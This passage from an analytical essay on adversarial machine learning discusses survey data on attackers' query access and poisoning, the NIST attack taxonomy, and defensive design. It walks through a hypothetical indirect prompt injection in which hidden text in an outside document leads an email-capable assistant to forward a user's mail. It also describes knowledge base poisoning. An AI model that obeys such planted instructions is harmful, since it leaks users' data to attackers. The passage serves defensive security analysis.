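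White-box evasion requires both the model and the chance to submit inputs, and an outsider could get both in only 4.1% of cases. Evasion without the model was possible in 34.6%. The number of permitted queries varied widely, and Grosse and colleagues compared it with the fewest queries that published black-box evasion attacks had needed.

| Queries an outsider may send | Published attacks that need this many | Share of participants |
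|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Few systems set their maximum at the number of queries that most published attacks need. But an attack also works where the limit is higher or absent, so one that needs 800 queries, like Papernot and colleagues' attack on the digit classifiers, would be feasible against the systems of at least 24% of the participants. Lowd and Meek's attack on naive Bayes, which needs a median of 261,000 test messages, would be feasible against hardly any systems except those of the 15.6% without a limit.

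Poisoning papers also assumed that attackers had generous access to training data. Grosse and colleagues took 16 of these papers from a survey by Cinà and others, and 13 let the attacker alter 10–30% of the training data. In practice, 71.6% of participants kept their training data closed to outsiders and only 6.6% made it public. Closed data can still be poisoned at the source, and 10% of the participants with closed data had taken more than three quarters of it from public sources. Also, 48.1% of all participants adapted models made by third parties, so an attacker who publishes a model with a backdoor may not need to alter their data.

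These results challenge the levels of knowledge and capability that researchers usually assume, but not the scheme itself. Grosse and colleagues use the scheme themselves, describing every attack by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. They found that the conditions for all six types of attack they examined existed in some companies. They propose adding a comparison of an attack's cost and benefit, because attackers will only go ahead if the benefit is greater.

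The survey measures opportunity for attacks, as reported by people who may not know of every leak or careless employee. There is less evidence about actual attacks. An earlier survey by Grosse and others found cases of both evasion and poisoning in companies, but few incidents are known, which may be because systems are closed or attacks go unnoticed. Biggio and Roli's examples of poisoning are the chatbot Tay and an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab fed misleading examples to its competitors through VirusTotal, a shared service for scanning files. These are weak evidence that attackers are poisoning systems, because the motives of Tay's users were unclear and Kaspersky denied the accusation.

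### The NIST taxonomy

NIST's official taxonomy keeps much of the adversary model. The 2025 edition sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as language models.

| | Cagliari model | NIST, predictive systems | NIST, added for generative systems |
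|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Integrity, availability, privacy | The same | Misuse |
| Stage | Training or test data | Training or deployment | – |
| Capability | Influence, and limits on changes to the data | Control of training data, test data, model or source code; limits on labels; query access | Control of resources that the model reads |
| Knowledge | Four components, four levels | White-box, gray-box, black-box | – |

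The Cagliari model's four components of knowledge don't include query access, so listing it as a capability fills a gap. The separate entry for labels is also useful because it distinguishes attackers who can choose the labels from those who can't, such as the SpamBayes attackers.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues loses some precision because it has no separate axis for attack specificity and uses "targeted" in both of its competing senses. In a targeted evasion attack, the attacker selects the output class, while a targeted poisoning attack aims at a few particular samples. The taxonomy also classifies attacks but does not require the designer to derive the best one from the description of the attacker. In this respect it is closer to the Berkeley group's table than to the 2014 framework.

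Vassilev and colleagues mostly support Biggio and Roli on the disputed history. They trace early evasion attacks to the spam papers of 2004 and 2005, and even to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. They also credit both the Cagliari group and Szegedy and colleagues with independently finding gradient-based attacks in 2013. Their support isn't entirely independent, because one of them, Alina Oprea, had worked with Biggio on TRIM.

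The main new goal is misuse, in which the attacker wants to get around restrictions the system's owner has imposed, for example to make a chatbot give instructions it would normally refuse. A separate category for misuse seems justified because the Cagliari model defines violations by what happens to the system and its legitimate users. In misuse, the attacker may be the only user involved, the system may do exactly what that user asks, and the harm falls on people who have never used it. One could still call misuse an integrity violation, since the system works normally for everybody else, and the designer can still treat the attack as a search for an input that produces a forbidden output.

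### An instruction hidden in a document

NIST's other important addition, control of resources, makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, the attacker puts hostile text in a document, web page or email that a language model reads on someone else's behalf. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant, which can also read the employee's mailbox and send messages, to summarize a document from outside the company. An attacker has placed instructions in the document to forward certain emails to an outside address.

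The attacker's goal is a privacy violation, which they achieve by making the assistant do something other than its task, an integrity violation. The attack is targeted if the document is meant for this employee, and indiscriminate if the attacker puts it on a public website and waits. It aims for a specific outcome, since a garbled summary would be useless to the attacker.

The attacker's knowledge is harder to describe. The attacker probably doesn't know the training data or the weights, but can practise on another assistant, much as with a surrogate classifier. It matters more whether the attacker knows which tools the assistant has, what instructions its developer gave it, and what the employee will ask. None of these appears in θ = (D, X, f, w). A designer can add them, and will have to, because an attacker who knows that the assistant can send email is in a very different position from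 one who doesn't.

As for capability, the attacker controls the document but not the employee's request or the developer's instructions. One can still write the attack in the general form of the Cagliari model:

maximize E[a(M(s, u, t))] over all documents t in T.

Here s stands for the developer's instructions, u for the user's request and M for the assistant's behaviour. The function a is 1 if the assistant forwards the emails and 0 otherwise. E averages over the requests the attacker expects and over any randomness in the assistant, and T contains every document the attacker can get the assistant to read. Nelson and colleagues' attacker similarly averaged over the words that might appear in a victim's next email.

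The formula is correct but helps the designer much less than it does with a spam filter. A classifier has a fixed list of classes, so an error is any output other than the true class, and the scores show how close the attacker is to causing one. The assistant can produce any text and take many actions. Most summaries it could write are neither right nor wrong, so "error-generic" no longer has a clear meaning, and someone has to decide what counts as a success for each harmful outcome.

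There is also no obvious way to measure how far an attack document is from an original. The PDF attacker modified a working malicious file, but this attacker can write the whole document, so there may be no original to compare it with. Counting words wouldn't help, because one short sentence may do more harm than a page of text. Even requiring the document to look normal to a person is a weak constraint, since attackers can hide text in parts that readers don't see.

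Without a distance, the security evaluation curve has no horizontal axis. The designer can use another quantity, such as the number of times an assistant reads the document. If the assistant obeys the hidden text in 2% of readings, independently each time, the chance of at least one success is 2% after one reading, 18% after ten and 87% after a hundred. This curve is usable, but it describes only one text. It doesn't show what a better text would achieve, and nobody can search all of T.

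The most serious difficulty is that the hostile input also acts as an instruction. Adding "campus" to an email changes only that email's score, whereas the text in the document changes what the assistant does with other data, in this case the mailbox. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compare it with an old flaw in which databases run a user's input as a command. The assistant may interpret the document correctly but still follow instructions from someone who isn't entitled to give them, and a model of misclassification doesn't cover that error.

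This also makes evasion and poisoning harder to distinguish. An attacker who inserts a document into a database that a language model retrieves from changes neither the training data nor the weights, yet the document can affect many later answers. Vassilev and colleagues call this knowledge base poisoning and cite research in which a single document was enough.

As of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues knew of no complete protection against prompt injection. Developers can train models to trust some sources more than others, or they can mark untrusted text or filter instructions out of it. Because all of these defenses can fail, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injection will sometimes succeed and build the rest of the system accordingly, for example by using several models with different permissions. If the model that reads outside documents can't send email, hidden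 text can still spoil its summary but can't make it forward messages. This limits the damage from a successful attack, which the curves for spam filters and malware detectors did not measure.

### Attacks nobody has imagined

Biggio and Roli close their survey by admitting that the adversary model covers only attacks that somebody has thought of. They borrow a distinction from a speech by former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Known unknowns are things we know we don't know, such as which words the next spammer will add. Unknown unknowns are things nobody has thought to ask about. Biggio and Roli write that modelling attacks relies on known unknowns, while unknown unknowns are unpredictable and are the real threat in many security problems.

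The admission applies even to a designer who follows all of Biggio and Roli's recommendations. Prompt injection fits the formula fairly well once someone has described it, but no designer in 2018 could have derived it from a table of attacks on classifiers, because classifiers don't follow instructions in their inputs.

Biggio and Roli suggest that learning systems should detect inputs unlike anything in their training data and ask a person for help when necessary. The phishing detector already did something like this by sending uncertain pages to analysts, who had to review 46 pages for every adversarial one. A security company may find that workload acceptable. But this doesn't catch malicious pages that the detector confidently accepts, and they point out that classifiers can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs.

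A novelty detector can respond only to differences that its features record. The iCub robot's rejection rule, for example, stopped working once altered pictures of detergent had the features of a cup. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that reliable detection is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Documents with hidden instructions may overlap with ordinary business documents, which also contain many instructions.

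Biggio and Roli also propose developing methods that explain a model's decisions, so that designers can see how it behaves on cases the training data doesn't represent and decide whether to trust it. They present this as a research direction and give no evidence that such methods would have revealed a particular attack in advance.

Biggio and Roli make a more modest suggestion earlier in the survey, when discussing game theory. They warn that real attackers' objectives may not match the ones researchers assume, since attacks, unlike board games, have no fixed rules. They recommend checking afterwards whether attackers behaved as assumed, and correcting the model if they didn't. The phishing study is a check of this kind. A designer who acted on its findings would add cropping, masking and blurring to the feasible set, and have analysts examine a sample of the pages the detector had confidently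 accepted.
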